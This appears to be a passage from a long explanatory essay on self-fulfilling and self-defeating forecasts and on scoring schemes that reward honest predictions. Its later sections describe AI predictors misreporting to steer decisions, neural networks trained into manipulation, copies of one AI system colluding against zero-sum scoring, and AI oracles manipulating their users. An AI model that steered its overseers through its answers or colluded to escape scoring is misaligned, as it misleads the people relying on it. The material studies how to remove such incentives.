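| **Accurate** | A bank with two correct forecasts publishes the lower failure probability, 0.1, and avoids a run. | A hospital forecasts survival of 0.2 for group B and withholds treatment that would have doubled it. |
| **Inaccurate** | A model forecasts a complication risk of 0.6, and treatment reduces the risk to 0.4. | The Epic Sepsis Model misses two thirds of patients with sepsis, which probably delays treatment for some of them. |

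## Should a forecaster count a fulfilled prediction as a success?

The hospital that withheld treatment from group B could review its refitted survival model at the end of the year and find nothing wrong, because the model forecast survival of 0.2 and one patient in five survived. Philosophers of science disagree about whether to judge a forecaster in this position only on accuracy or also on the forecast's effects. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi would keep accuracy as the aim and have institutions manage the effects openly. Another possible view is that neither fulfilment nor failure shows much, and that a reviewer should ask what would have happened without the forecast.

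### Judging forecasts by accuracy alone

Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard argue that scientists should supply predictions and explanations and leave value judgements to the public and its representatives (reported in Ortmann 2025, *Performative Paternalism*). Suppose a government must weigh the deaths that closing schools would prevent against the harm to pupils. Closure would prevent 1,000 deaths, but a modeller who favours it reports 3,000. Because the modeller chose that figure for its effect on ministers, the modeller has largely made the decision for them. An accurate figure would be equally useful to ministers who favour closure and ministers who oppose it.

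Accuracy does not always determine which forecast to publish. Two forecasts about a bank may each come true if published, though one would do so by causing a run. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* points out that people use predictions to support decisions, so accuracy is not a forecaster's only task. A forecaster's record of accuracy may also result from their own influence on events.

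### How a fulfilled prediction hides a mistake

King and Mertens trace most self-fulfilling predictions to what they call a *process mistake*, in which people treat something as given although their own work influences it. A credit agency, for example, treats risk as a fact about the borrower, but a bad score can itself make default more likely. Nobody intends this result. If asked to justify it, the agency can reply that it only makes predictions, and the lender that it only acts on them. Dividing the work makes the mistake harder to notice. King and Mertens quote a *Harvard Business Review* article that advised companies to separate their statisticians from the managers who use the results.

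King and Mertens's main example concerns two police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be highest. A software bug has made the forecasts random, but nobody knows this. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the forecast hotspots. Captain Rotation rotates which officers work there, to share the hard work, but does not change the number of officers in any area. King and Mertens later add Captain Avoidance, who keeps officers away from the hotspots to reduce their stress.

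Suppose that 100 offences take place in every area each month. The police record 20 of them with normal patrols, 30 with extra patrols and 10 with few patrols.

| Captain | Recorded offences per hotspot | Recorded offences per area elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 30 | 20 |
| Rotation | 20 | 20 |
| Avoidance | 10 | 20 |

Captain Rotation can see that the forecasts failed and ask why. Captain Deployment sees 50 per cent more crime in the hotspots and concludes that the forecasts work. She is likely to trust the next forecasts more, which King and Mertens call a credibility feedback loop. If the data scientists then add her figures to their data, later forecasts will favour the areas the bug happened to pick. King and Mertens call this an outcome feedback loop.

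Checking the forecasts carefully would only reassure Captain Deployment further, because every comparison uses figures that her patrols have changed. She could discover the problem by not acting on the forecasts for some areas and comparing those areas with the rest. But King and Mertens note that people often need predictions before anyone can run a controlled study.

They consider self-defeating predictions less dangerous in this respect, because a failed prediction shows people that something has gone wrong, though not what. Suppose the bug is fixed and the hotspots do have 200 offences each. With few patrols, the police record one in ten, or 20, the same number they record elsewhere. Captain Avoidance would conclude that the forecasts were useless, even though they were right.

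### When people heed a warning

A good forecaster can lose credibility in the same way, a problem known as the predictor's dilemma. A flood agency warns a town, the town builds a barrier, and the streets stay dry. The warning then looks like a false alarm to residents who remember what the barrier cost, and they may ignore the next warning. An agency that cares about its reputation may therefore warn too rarely. A politician may also spend too little on precautions because voters notice the expense more than the flood they avoided.

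This outcome is not inevitable. An official who gives no warning before a flood may lose their job, which is a reason to warn too often. People may also be glad they took a precaution for its own sake. For example, a pupil who is told they will fail may study harder, pass and learn the subject. The agency can partly protect itself by saying what it expects both with and without a barrier. If the barrier holds, though, residents still have to take the agency's word for what would have happened without it.

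### Judging forecasts by what they do

The idea of a performative utterance comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. He judged such utterances by whether they achieve what the speaker used them for, rather than by whether they are true, and called them "happy" if they succeed and "unhappy" if they fail. A bet that nobody accepts, for example, is unhappy.

Van Basshuysen (2023), in *Austinian model evaluation*, applies this test to scientific models. He assumes that a model is good if it is adequate for its purpose, and argues that its purpose can be to change the world. His main example is mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for auctions, school admissions and organ donation. Its practitioners choose rules that give people a reason to behave as the model assumes. An auction meant to raise revenue succeeds if it does so, and a design that succeeds in one place can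 fail in another. Several European countries copied Britain's successful auction of mobile-phone frequencies without enough attention to local differences, and their auctions failed.

Van Basshuysen argues that this type of success differs from accurate prediction. Suppose modellers advise a government to pay people to get vaccinated, and correctly predict that enough people will then do so. If those people would have been vaccinated anyway to protect their families, the model changed nothing and its use was unhappy. Its use can be unhappy even if the money did motivate them, provided it only replaced an unselfish motive that would have been sufficient. King and Mertens would call this second case an operative self-fulfilling prediction, so a self-fulfilling prediction can still fail van Basshuysen's test.

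However, auctions are a weak analogy for forecasts. A government imposes auction rules openly, and nobody mistakes them for a description of what bidders would otherwise do, whereas people usually act on a forecast because they think it describes what is likely. The government also decides what the auction is for, but a forecaster who aims at a good effect must first decide which effects are good.

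### Keeping the forecaster's preferences out

Khosrowi answers with a principle he calls orthogonality. As Ortmann explains it, modellers' choices should not depend on which outcome they consider desirable. A modeller who wants schools closed and one who wants them open should therefore choose the same assumptions. People may judge afterwards whether a model's effects were good, but modellers should not build or select a model to produce those effects. Khosrowi suggests that institutions could support this by separating modelling from political decisions more clearly and making both more transparent.

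Khosrowi argues that a forecaster who includes the public's reaction in the model, as Grunberg and Modigliani proposed, still makes a political choice between outcomes. In the election with a bandwagon effect, publishing the uncorrected forecast of 45 per cent gives the candidate 44 per cent of the vote, while publishing the correct forecast of 43.75 per cent gives 43.75 per cent. Choosing the accurate forecast therefore lowers the candidate's share by a quarter of a percentage point, whatever the forecaster's reason for choosing it.

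Ortmann objects that, under orthogonality, scientists must ignore effects they can foresee. The problem is sharpest when a forecast that a bank will survive and a forecast that it will fail would each come true if published. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, and under orthogonality the forecaster may not choose the first on the grounds that it saves the bank. The forecaster could refer the choice to a regulator, which fits Khosrowi's division of labour. But the regulator may need to decide in private, since announcing that a forecast of failure would also be correct could start a run.

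### Asking what would have happened otherwise

The vaccination and police examples suggest comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the forecast. This would show that Captain Deployment's forecasts were worthless and that the flood warning was right. It would also distinguish a model that predicts behaviour well from one that changes it.

Van Basshuysen describes a case in which researchers had to determine whether the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for pricing options, had simply described the market well or had changed it. Market prices differed widely from the formula's predictions before it was published. After traders adopted it, the differences shrank rapidly, which suggested that their use of the formula had changed the prices. Such a comparison is persuasive only if nothing else important changed at the same time.

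Usually no good comparison is available. Ortmann warns that modellers could defend any bad model by saying it would have been right if the public had not reacted to it. The world without the forecast may also be the wrong standard. The forecaster who publishes 0.4375 has allowed for the voters' reaction and is exactly right about the result, but the candidate would have won 0.45 of the vote without a published forecast. A reviewer who used 0.45 as the standard would mark a correct forecast as wrong. The comparison shows how the forecast changed the result, but it tests accuracy only if the forecaster claimed to predict what would happen without the forecast.

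### Pandemic projections

In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021), van Basshuysen, White, Khosrowi and Frisch argue that a Covid-19 model by a team at Imperial College London may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. Such influence can make a model's predictions less accurate, but it can also be another kind of success if it changes the course of the epidemic. Many models predicted exponential growth in cases, but growth was often only linear. Ortmann reports that Joseph Friedman and colleagues attributed the overestimates largely to people changing their behaviour in response to published predictions.

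The death toll alone doesn't show whether a model was good. Suppose a model projects 1,000 deaths if nobody takes precautions, but people do take them and 100 die. The projection may have been right, in which case the precautions saved 900 lives. Or there may have been only 150 deaths without precautions, in which case they saved 50. The forecaster can claim to have given a useful warning in both cases, but in the second the projection was more than six times the true figure, and people may have accepted restrictions they would otherwise have rejected.

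Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues judged that the models' effects had largely matched the public's wish to control the epidemic. Winsberg and Harvard replied that reasonable people could disagree about whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Elsewhere, Winsberg quotes a claim that the first Imperial projections included worst cases "that would never happen" to spur leaders into action, and asks whether modellers deserve praise for this. A gap between projection and outcome is not evidence for that claim, which is about the modellers' intentions.

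Van Basshuysen and his co-authors held in 2021 that a model's effects could count in its favour afterwards but should not guide its construction. They did not defend exaggeration, and wrote that "there should be no wishful modelling". They compared an epidemiological model to a doctor who warns a patient about an unhealthy lifestyle and has done well if the patient changes their habits. Ortmann points out that such a doctor intends from the start to change the patient's behaviour, so the comparison does not fit a rule against building a model for its effects. The doctor also says what will happen if the patient carries on as before, so a change of habits does not make the warning false.

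### Election forecasts

Most people agree that fewer deaths in an epidemic are better. An election forecaster who aimed at good effects could not rely on such agreement, because any effect on the result helps one candidate and hurts another.

Suppose a candidate has 520,000 supporters and the opponent has 480,000, and a forecaster gives the candidate a 90 per cent chance of winning. The forecast could be self-defeating if some supporters decide that their votes are unnecessary and stay at home. If all the opponent's supporters vote, more than 40,000 of the candidate's supporters, or nearly 8 per cent, would have to stay at home to change the winner. In a race of 501,000 to 499,000, just over 2,000 would be enough. Even small effects, like those in the review Rochberg reported, could decide the closer race.

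If the favourite loses, that doesn't show that the forecast caused the loss, or even that it was wrong, because candidates with a 90 per cent chance of winning should lose one time in ten. Nor does a win show that the forecast caused it or was right. It is more helpful to check whether the way the forecaster presents the race is independent of who is ahead. The forecaster can describe the same race as a 90 per cent chance of victory or as an expected 52 per cent of the vote, and some readers may take the first to mean a landslide. Both descriptions can be accurate, so accuracy doesn't decide between them, but the forecaster can choose one before knowing who is ahead and use it whichever candidate leads.

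### Is forecasting for effect deceptive?

Critics object that a forecaster who picks a figure for its effect deceives people. Ortmann divides this objection into four complaints: the forecaster presents an attempt to influence people as a description, takes on a role that belongs to politicians, misrepresents the subject of the forecast, and may impose an outcome that some people do not want.

The deception can also destroy the trust it depends on. Suppose the flood agency believes the chance of a flood is 0.3 but announces 0.6 so that more people will leave. After enough warnings, residents notice that floods follow only three in ten of them and start to treat 0.6 as 0.3. The exaggeration then stops working, and residents also discount the warning when the agency does believe the chance is 0.6.

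Van Basshuysen agrees that a modeller who exaggerates the danger of a disease to increase vaccination acts illegitimately, even if more people benefit. He thinks the deception makes this wrong, and that a modeller may still aim to raise vaccination by publishing the true risk. Ortmann adds that some people influence outcomes openly and with a mandate. For example, a central bank may publish predictions to steady expectations of inflation, and people know this is part of its job.

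Ortmann goes further and argues that it is sometimes acceptable for scientists to influence people without their consent. His example comes from Matthew Kopec, who worried about a popular model of climate negotiations in which each country gains by continuing to emit, whatever the others do. Governments that believe the model may decide not to cut emissions, and so fulfil its prediction. Scientists can keep using the model, replace it or say nothing, but each choice affects the negotiations. Ortmann concludes that some paternalism is unavoidable and therefore justifiable.

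The argument shows that at least one of these choices must be permissible, but not that scientists may choose a model because they prefer its effects. They could replace the model because it leaves out a cause of the behaviour it describes, a reason Ortmann also gives. He assumes that they cannot explain the problem publicly, for instance because a summary for policymakers has no room for an explanation. If they can explain it, they have much less need to act without consent.

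One person can deliberately use a self-fulfilling prediction while others are unaware of its effect, as the researchers did in the American school experiment. But King and Mertens claim that a fully informed group cannot do this. They argue that once everyone knows a "prediction" is only a means of bringing about the outcome, it is no longer a prediction.

The bank with two correct forecasts tests this claim. A supervisor announces a failure probability of 0.1 and openly says that she chose it over 0.9 because it will prevent a run. Each depositor has reason to believe her, because the probability really is 0.1 if the others do. Her announcement is accurate, and she deceives nobody. King and Mertens could reply that the announcement coordinates depositors and is not a genuine prediction, but then their claim is mainly about what the word "prediction" means.

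Their claim does identify a real restriction, which is that a forecaster can steer a fully informed public only by choosing among fixed points. If 0.9 were the only correct forecast, the supervisor could not save the bank by announcing 0.1, because depositors who knew the response function would see that the figure was false. Choosing among fixed points still gives the supervisor considerable power, and *Performative Power in Science* offers a framework for explaining why concentrating such power is a problem. A single trusted supervisor can decide which of the two forecasts depositors will believe, but one of fifty competing forecasters probably cannot.

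## Can a forecaster's reward be tied to the decision-maker's goal?

A supervisor who has two correct forecasts for a bank can avoid choosing between them by publishing a conditional forecast, such as that the bank will fail with probability 0.1 if depositors leave their money in and 0.9 if they rush to withdraw it. Both figures stay correct whatever the depositors do. A decision-maker can use such forecasts to compare options, but rewarding accuracy can give the forecaster a reason to lie about the best option.

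### When does a conditional forecast escape its own influence?

Suppose a hospital asks how likely a patient is to recover with surgery and how likely with a drug, and then picks a treatment. If the forecast affects only which treatment the patient receives, it doesn't change the chance of recovery under either treatment, so each treatment has one correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues call such a prediction target "forecast-invariant". One of their examples is the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, which predicts global temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

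This protection fails if the forecast also affects recovery in some other way. Suppose surgery gives the patient a 0.5 chance of recovery, but a patient who hears a forecast above 0.45 becomes complacent and skips the exercises after surgery, which cuts the chance to 0.4. Any forecast above 0.45 is then too high, and any forecast of 0.45 or lower is too low.

Suppose we know which things can affect which, but not how. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is then certain to exist if and only if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the conditions it lists. If it can affect the outcome in any other way, people might react in a way that makes every forecast wrong, as the complacent patient does. If they react more mildly, a correct forecast may still exist. For example, if a good forecast encouraged the patient, so that the chance of recovery after surgery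 was 0.4 + 0.2p, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. But to find it, the forecaster would have to know how the patient reacts, and conditional forecasts were supposed to remove that need.

The forecaster can restore the protection by adding conditions, such as surgery with exercises and surgery without them. Vague options should also be split up this way. In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules*, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about the dishes. A forecast that the professor will dislike one restaurant may lead them to order something cheap there and dislike it as a result. Forecasting every dish would remove this effect but would require many more forecasts.

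Boeken and colleagues note that some forecasters of Covid-19 cases in Germany and Poland took a simpler approach, predicting only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could much affect case numbers.

### How a reward for accuracy distorts the choice

Now suppose the forecast affects only the choice of treatment. The patient recovers with probability 0.5 after surgery and 0.25 with the drug, and the hospital picks whichever treatment has the higher forecast. The hospital rewards the forecaster for a low Brier loss on the treatment it uses.

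| Forecast for surgery | Forecast for the drug | Treatment chosen | Chance of recovery | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Surgery | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Drug | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

The forecaster does better by understating the chance of recovery after surgery, so that the patient gets the drug instead. This halves the patient's chance of recovery, but the drug's result is easier to predict because the drug usually fails. The forecast for the drug is accurate, and nobody tests the false forecast for surgery because nobody operates, so an auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find nothing wrong.

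Boeken and colleagues adapted these numbers from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), in which Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that the problem affects all symmetric scoring rules. These rules treat all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "recovery" and "no recovery" doesn't change the score. If the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric rule can guarantee that a single forecaster will reveal the best option and honestly forecast its outcome.

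Tying a forecaster's reward to the decision-maker's goal is difficult when the outcome depends on the action, because nobody sees what the other action would have done. A surgeon's patient, for example, cannot check how the alternative would have turned out. A farmer who asks whether to cover a crop tonight can, because covering it has no effect on whether there is a frost. In the morning the farmer can work out what the advice was worth, even without having followed it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows that an adviser paid according to that worth does best by recommending the action with the highest expected value.

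Markets have a similar problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each possible action. The decision-maker takes the action with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's forecast is a 2/3 chance of making a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

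The market pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. If this expert honestly lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast needed no correction. If the expert also falsely reports that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The expert therefore profits by steering the company to the option that the market had misjudged, despite believing it is the worse one.

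### The general impossibility result

In the hospital example, the forecast for the chosen treatment was at least accurate. Boeken and colleagues show that even the forecast for the chosen action can be inaccurate if the decision-maker's reaction to forecasts is unrestricted.

Suppose instead that the patient recovers with probability 0.1 on the drug and 0.5 after surgery, and that the hospital has an odd rule of using the drug only when the forecast for it is exactly 0.2. An honest forecaster reports 0.1 for the drug, so the hospital operates, and the expected loss is 0.25. A forecaster who reports 0.2 gets the drug chosen and has an expected loss of only 0.10, of which 0.09 comes from the unpredictability of the outcome and 0.01 from the error in the forecast.

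The same construction works against any scoring rule that can score a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event above a correct forecast of a hard one. The Brier loss and other familiar rules can all do this. So conditional forecasts have correct answers when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, but no ordinary scoring rule gives the forecaster a reason to report those answers under every possible reaction by the decision-maker. No real hospital would follow the decision rule in the example, however, and the known remedies restrict how the decision-maker reacts or change what the forecaster is rewarded for.

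### Choosing at random

The hospital could test the false forecast for surgery by sometimes operating anyway, but random choice alone does not ensure that honesty minimizes the forecaster's expected loss. In the last example, suppose the hospital gives the drug with probability 0.75 when the forecast for it is 0.2 and with probability 0.25 otherwise. The expected loss is then 0.21 for the honest forecast and about 0.14 for the misreport.

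Chen and colleagues add a correction, which is to divide the score by the probability with which the decision-maker chose the action. Return to the original chances of 0.5 for surgery and 0.25 for the drug. Suppose the hospital gives the treatment with the better forecast to 90 per cent of patients, picked at random, and the other treatment to 10 per cent. An honest forecaster's expected loss is

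0.9 × (0.25/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.1875/0.1) = 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375.

The probabilities cancel, so each treatment counts as if the hospital were certain to test it. If the forecaster reports 0.2 for surgery, most patients get the drug, but the expected loss is 0.34 + 0.1875 = 0.5275. This is 0.09 more than with an honest forecast, and the increase equals the squared error of the false forecast. The forecaster can still change which treatment most patients receive, but gains nothing from doing so.

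Chen and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who wants to reward honest forecasts for every action must give every action some chance of being chosen. In the example, this lowers the recovery rate from 50 per cent to 47.5, which means 25 fewer recoveries per 1,000 patients. If the hospital gave the drug to only 1 per cent of patients, there would be only 2.5 fewer recoveries per 1,000, but it would have to multiply the forecaster's loss on those patients by 100, so the forecaster's reward would depend heavily on a few cases.

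Some options are too bad to try. A government could not sensibly promise to do nothing about one epidemic in a hundred. *Joint Scoring Rules* makes this objection, and adds that people may not know the exact probability with which they would choose each action. Developers who train an AI system this way also need a lot of data when some actions are very rare. The remedy is most attractive when the decision-maker does not know which option is better and would run a randomized trial anyway.

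### Paying the forecaster a share

A company can give a consultant shares instead of paying for accuracy. The consultant then wants the company to do well and has no reason to recommend a predictable failure. In the hospital example, a forecaster who receives a fixed sum for each recovery earns twice as much, on average, when the hospital operates.

Paying a forecaster a fixed sum for each recovery encourages forecasts that lead to the best choice, but they need not be accurate. Boeken and colleagues point out that many wrong forecasts earn as much as the correct one. For example, if surgery is the better treatment, a forecaster could wrongly report a 0.9 chance of recovery with surgery and 0.1 with the drug, and the hospital would still operate.

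Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* solves part of this problem by having the forecaster buy shares at a rising price. In a medical example, a whole share pays £1,000 if the patient recovers, and the forecaster can buy any fraction of one. The price starts at zero and rises in proportion to the amount bought, reaching a rate of £500 a share when the forecaster holds half a share. A forecaster who recommends surgery and believes it works half the time stops buying at that point. The half share costs £125 and pays £250 on average, for a gain of £125. If the same forecaster believes the drug works a quarter of the time, recommending it would lead them to buy a quarter of a share and gain £31.25 on average. The forecaster therefore expects to earn the most by recommending the treatment they think is most likely to work, and the size of the purchase shows how likely they think recovery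 is.

With only two outcomes, the hospital learns everything about the recommended treatment from this. With more outcomes, it learns only the expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose full recovery is worth 1 and no recovery 0, and therapy always brings a partial recovery worth 0.5. If surgery has an even chance of full recovery or none, the two treatments have the same expected utility, but a patient would want to know which one was risky. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no payment scheme can strictly reward the expert for revealing these probabilities and still guarantee the best recommendation whatever the expert believes. A reward for predicting the exact outcome would favour therapy, because its outcome is certain, even if partial recovery were worth slightly less than 0.5 and surgery were therefore the better choice.

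The same requirement limits how a decision-maker can pay several experts. None of them may profit when the project fails, so they can't be allowed to short-sell, or bet that the shares will fall. The decision-maker also can't pay experts according to how far they change its mind, as a prediction market does. An expert who turns out to know nothing useful still earns money on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's pay by how valuable their type of information seemed before anyone reported.

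Paying a forecaster in shares also requires the decision-maker to state and measure what it wants. A company has a share price, but a hospital would have to put a value on years of life, pain and disability, and might wait years to find out what to pay. The forecaster would have no reason to protect anything the hospital left out. *Joint Scoring Rules* also raises the worry that an outcome might change what the decision-maker wants, or stop it from reporting the outcome honestly. For example, an AI system rewarded according to a manager's satisfaction would gain from any action that made the manager easier to satisfy.

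The forecaster may also have other interests. An engineer who would earn £10,000 from building a wind farm would need a large share in the company's profits to gain from giving honest advice about solar. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier to compensate experts for what they lose when the decision goes against them. The company would pay the engineer £10,000 if it chose solar, and could then reward accuracy in the usual way. But Boutilier's model covers forecasts of events that the decision does not affect, and the company needs to know what the engineer stands to lose.

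Good information may also be expensive to acquire. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a decision-maker who never learns what the experts could have found out or what it cost them. They look for the payment scheme with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the ideal result.

### Adding a bonus for accuracy

A decision-maker who wants both an accurate forecast and a good recommendation can reward the forecaster for both, provided the reward for accuracy is small. Boeken and colleagues propose adding an accuracy score, multiplied by a small weight, to the decision-maker's utility. Both the utility and the score must lie between 0 and 1.

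In the hospital example, let recovery be worth 1, let the accuracy score be 1 minus the Brier loss, and let the weight be 0.2. The expected payments are

- honest forecasts, leading to surgery: 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.65;
- 0.2 for surgery, leading to the drug: 0.25 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.1875) = 0.4125;
- 0.9 for surgery, leading to surgery: 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.41) = 0.618.

Misreporting to steer the hospital to the drug gains 0.0125 in accuracy but loses 0.25 in utility. Exaggerating the forecast for surgery now reduces the forecaster's payment too, which it did not do under a fixed sum for each recovery. The forecast for the drug is still unchecked, so any figure below 0.5 would earn the same payment.

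The weight has to be smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two actions. A forecaster who switches the decision to a worse action then loses at least that gap and gains at most the weight, which is the maximum accuracy bonus. In this example the gap is 0.25, so a weight of 0.2 is safe. The condition is stricter than the example needs, since the switch reduces the Brier loss by only 0.0625 and would increase the forecaster's reward only if the weight were above 4.

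Other cases need the stricter condition. Suppose the alternative to surgery is therapy that always brings a partial recovery, now worth 0.46, and the bonus rewards accurate forecasts of whether the patient will recover fully. Surgery still earns an honest forecaster 0.65. Therapy earns 0.46 + 0.2 = 0.66, because the patient is certain not to recover fully. The forecaster therefore gains by reporting a 0.4 chance of full recovery with surgery, so that the hospital chooses therapy. The treatments differ in value by 0.04, so a weight below 0.04 on the bonus would remove the incentive to misreport.

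This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof, because it covers every belief an expert might hold, including beliefs on which two actions are nearly tied. Boeken and colleagues assume the decision-maker knows in advance of a minimum gap between the options. They suggest this is reasonable for a high-risk, high-reward choice, such as whether to perform a risky operation or run a bold marketing campaign. But often the decision-maker is asking for forecasts because it doesn't know how far apart the options are.

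However, a mistake about the gap does limited damage, because whatever the gap is, the forecaster will never steer the decision to an action that is worse by more than the weight. With a weight of 0.01, the hospital loses at most 0.01 in expected utility. But a bonus this small may not make a careful forecast worth the effort.

### Making forecasters compete

If the decision-maker cannot put a value on outcomes, it can ask two or more forecasters and pay each for being more accurate than the others. Rubi Hudson analyses this scheme in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Each forecaster's score is their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the rest, so the scores always add up to zero. The decision-maker can also pay everyone a fixed fee. An easily predicted action raises everyone's accuracy equally, so nobody gains by steering the decision towards it.

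The decision-maker also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, it believes the most favourable forecast for each action, then picks the action that looks best on those forecasts. Suppose forecasters A and B both correctly report a 0.25 chance of recovery with the drug, and the true chance with surgery is 0.5, as before.

| A's forecast for surgery | B's forecast for surgery | Treatment chosen | A's score | B's score |
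|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Surgery | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Surgery | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Drug | 0 | 0 |

If A alone understates surgery, the hospital believes B and operates, and A loses. If both understate it, the hospital uses the drug and both score zero, but either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth. Exaggeration also fails. If both reported 0.9 for the drug, A could gain 0.65², or about 0.42, by switching to 0.25, since B's forecast would still lead the hospital to use the drug.

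Hudson proves that the hospital picks the best action, and all the forecasts for that action are honest, in every equilibrium (a situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing only their own forecasts). The hospital need not choose at random or tell anyone what it values. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scheme with this guarantee must be zero-sum, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. This second theorem does not apply to selling shares, which is not symmetric because it pays more for outcomes that the decision-maker prefers.

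When experts disagree, it can be hard for a decision-maker to believe the most favourable forecast, because that means ignoring everyone else. Averaging the forecasts works for two forecasters if the decision-maker maximises expected utility. With a larger group, a false consensus can survive. Suppose ten forecasters all report that surgery never works and that the drug works a quarter of the time. If one of them honestly reported 0.5 for surgery instead, the average would rise only to 0.05. The hospital would still choose the drug, so nobody would discover the mistake. Several forecasters would have to change their reports together to change the decision. Another solution is to occasionally leave each forecaster out of the average, at random.

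Forecasters have no reason to lie about actions that are not taken, but they also have little reason to be careful, so their forecasts for those actions are less reliable. The decision-maker can get honest forecasts for more actions by choosing among them at random. It can limit this random choice to actions it is willing to take, which the scheme of Chen and colleagues does not allow.

The method can also handle long lists of options, such as every dish at every restaurant. The decision-maker asks the forecasters to compare the two halves of the list, keeps the better half, and repeats until one option is left. With 1,024 options, this takes ten comparisons.

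### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks in an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker with randomly generated preferences tended to choose the actions that looked best based on the networks' forecasts. Training accounted for both the accuracy of each network's forecasts and their effect on the decision. Ordinary training omits that effect, so the experiment shows how networks behave when they have an incentive to influence the decision, but not how often that incentive arises.

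Networks trained only for accuracy became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, utility and accuracy across all actions both kept rising.

In another experiment, Hudson tried to retrain networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Zero-sum training against an exact copy of the network worked about as well as removing the reward for manipulation. Training against a slightly different version reduced manipulation faster and by more. The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier loss or added more forecasters, but all the tests used the same artificial setting.

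### Collusion and unequal knowledge

The theorems assume that each forecaster takes the others' forecasts as given. Forecasters who can make a deal are harder to control. Suppose the drug's manufacturer pays A and B to report 0.2 for surgery. Their scores still add up to zero, so together they lose nothing by lying. Either could gain 0.09 by breaking the deal, but the manufacturer can prevent this by paying more than that for a false report, or by withholding payment from anyone who breaks the deal. Two copies of one AI system might not even need a deal. If they always give the same answer to the same question, they score zero whether it is right or wrong.

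Hudson also assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and leaves relaxing this assumption to future work. Without it, a forecaster who knows more than a rival can gain by steering the decision. Suppose A knows that the chances of recovery are 0.5 with surgery and 0.25 with the drug, while B honestly believes they are 0.4 and 0.45. If A is honest, the hospital operates and A scores 0.1² = 0.01 for being closer to the truth. If A copies B's 0.4 for surgery, the hospital uses the drug and A scores 0.2² = 0.04. Like the expert in the energy market, A does best when the decision-maker picks the option the rival misjudged most.

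## Can a predictor be designed to gain nothing from its influence?

Even when forecasters compete, one who knows more than a rival can gain from steering a decision. AI safety researchers have looked for designs in which a predictor's influence on events never improves its score.

Interest in such predictors comes from a proposal for making advanced AI safer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system that pursues goals in the world will probably come to seek power and self-preservation, almost whatever its goals are. It proposes instead building a system that only explains and predicts. But people act on the answers of such an oracle, and *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) warns that a very capable one could manipulate its users through answers alone.

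The company whose lenders charge more when an agency forecasts default shows how the designs differ. Suppose its only correct forecast is 0.6, with

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p,

and suppose the chance of default is 0.3 if the agency publishes nothing. An agency that minimises its expected Brier loss then announces that default is certain, which raises the true chance to 0.8.

### Scoring only unread answers

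Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle*, a version of which appeared in Armstrong's simulation, works as follows:

1. The operators ask a question, such as what a share price will be in three months, and the oracle produces an answer.
2. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
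3. On all other occasions, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer.

The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where S(F, o) is the score for answer o when the outcome is F, and I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. The reward is zero whenever people read the answer, so the oracle cannot gain by influencing them. It does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer, which is 0.3 for the company. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram of two worlds, the real one, where people read the answer, and a hypothetical one, where they don't. The reward depends only on the hypothetical world, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions in the real one.

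The answer may be wrong once people do read it. When lenders see the forecast of 0.3, the chance of default rises to 0.45. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this effect by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been and 60 per cent of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on read ones. For example, a company that would otherwise have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true when read.

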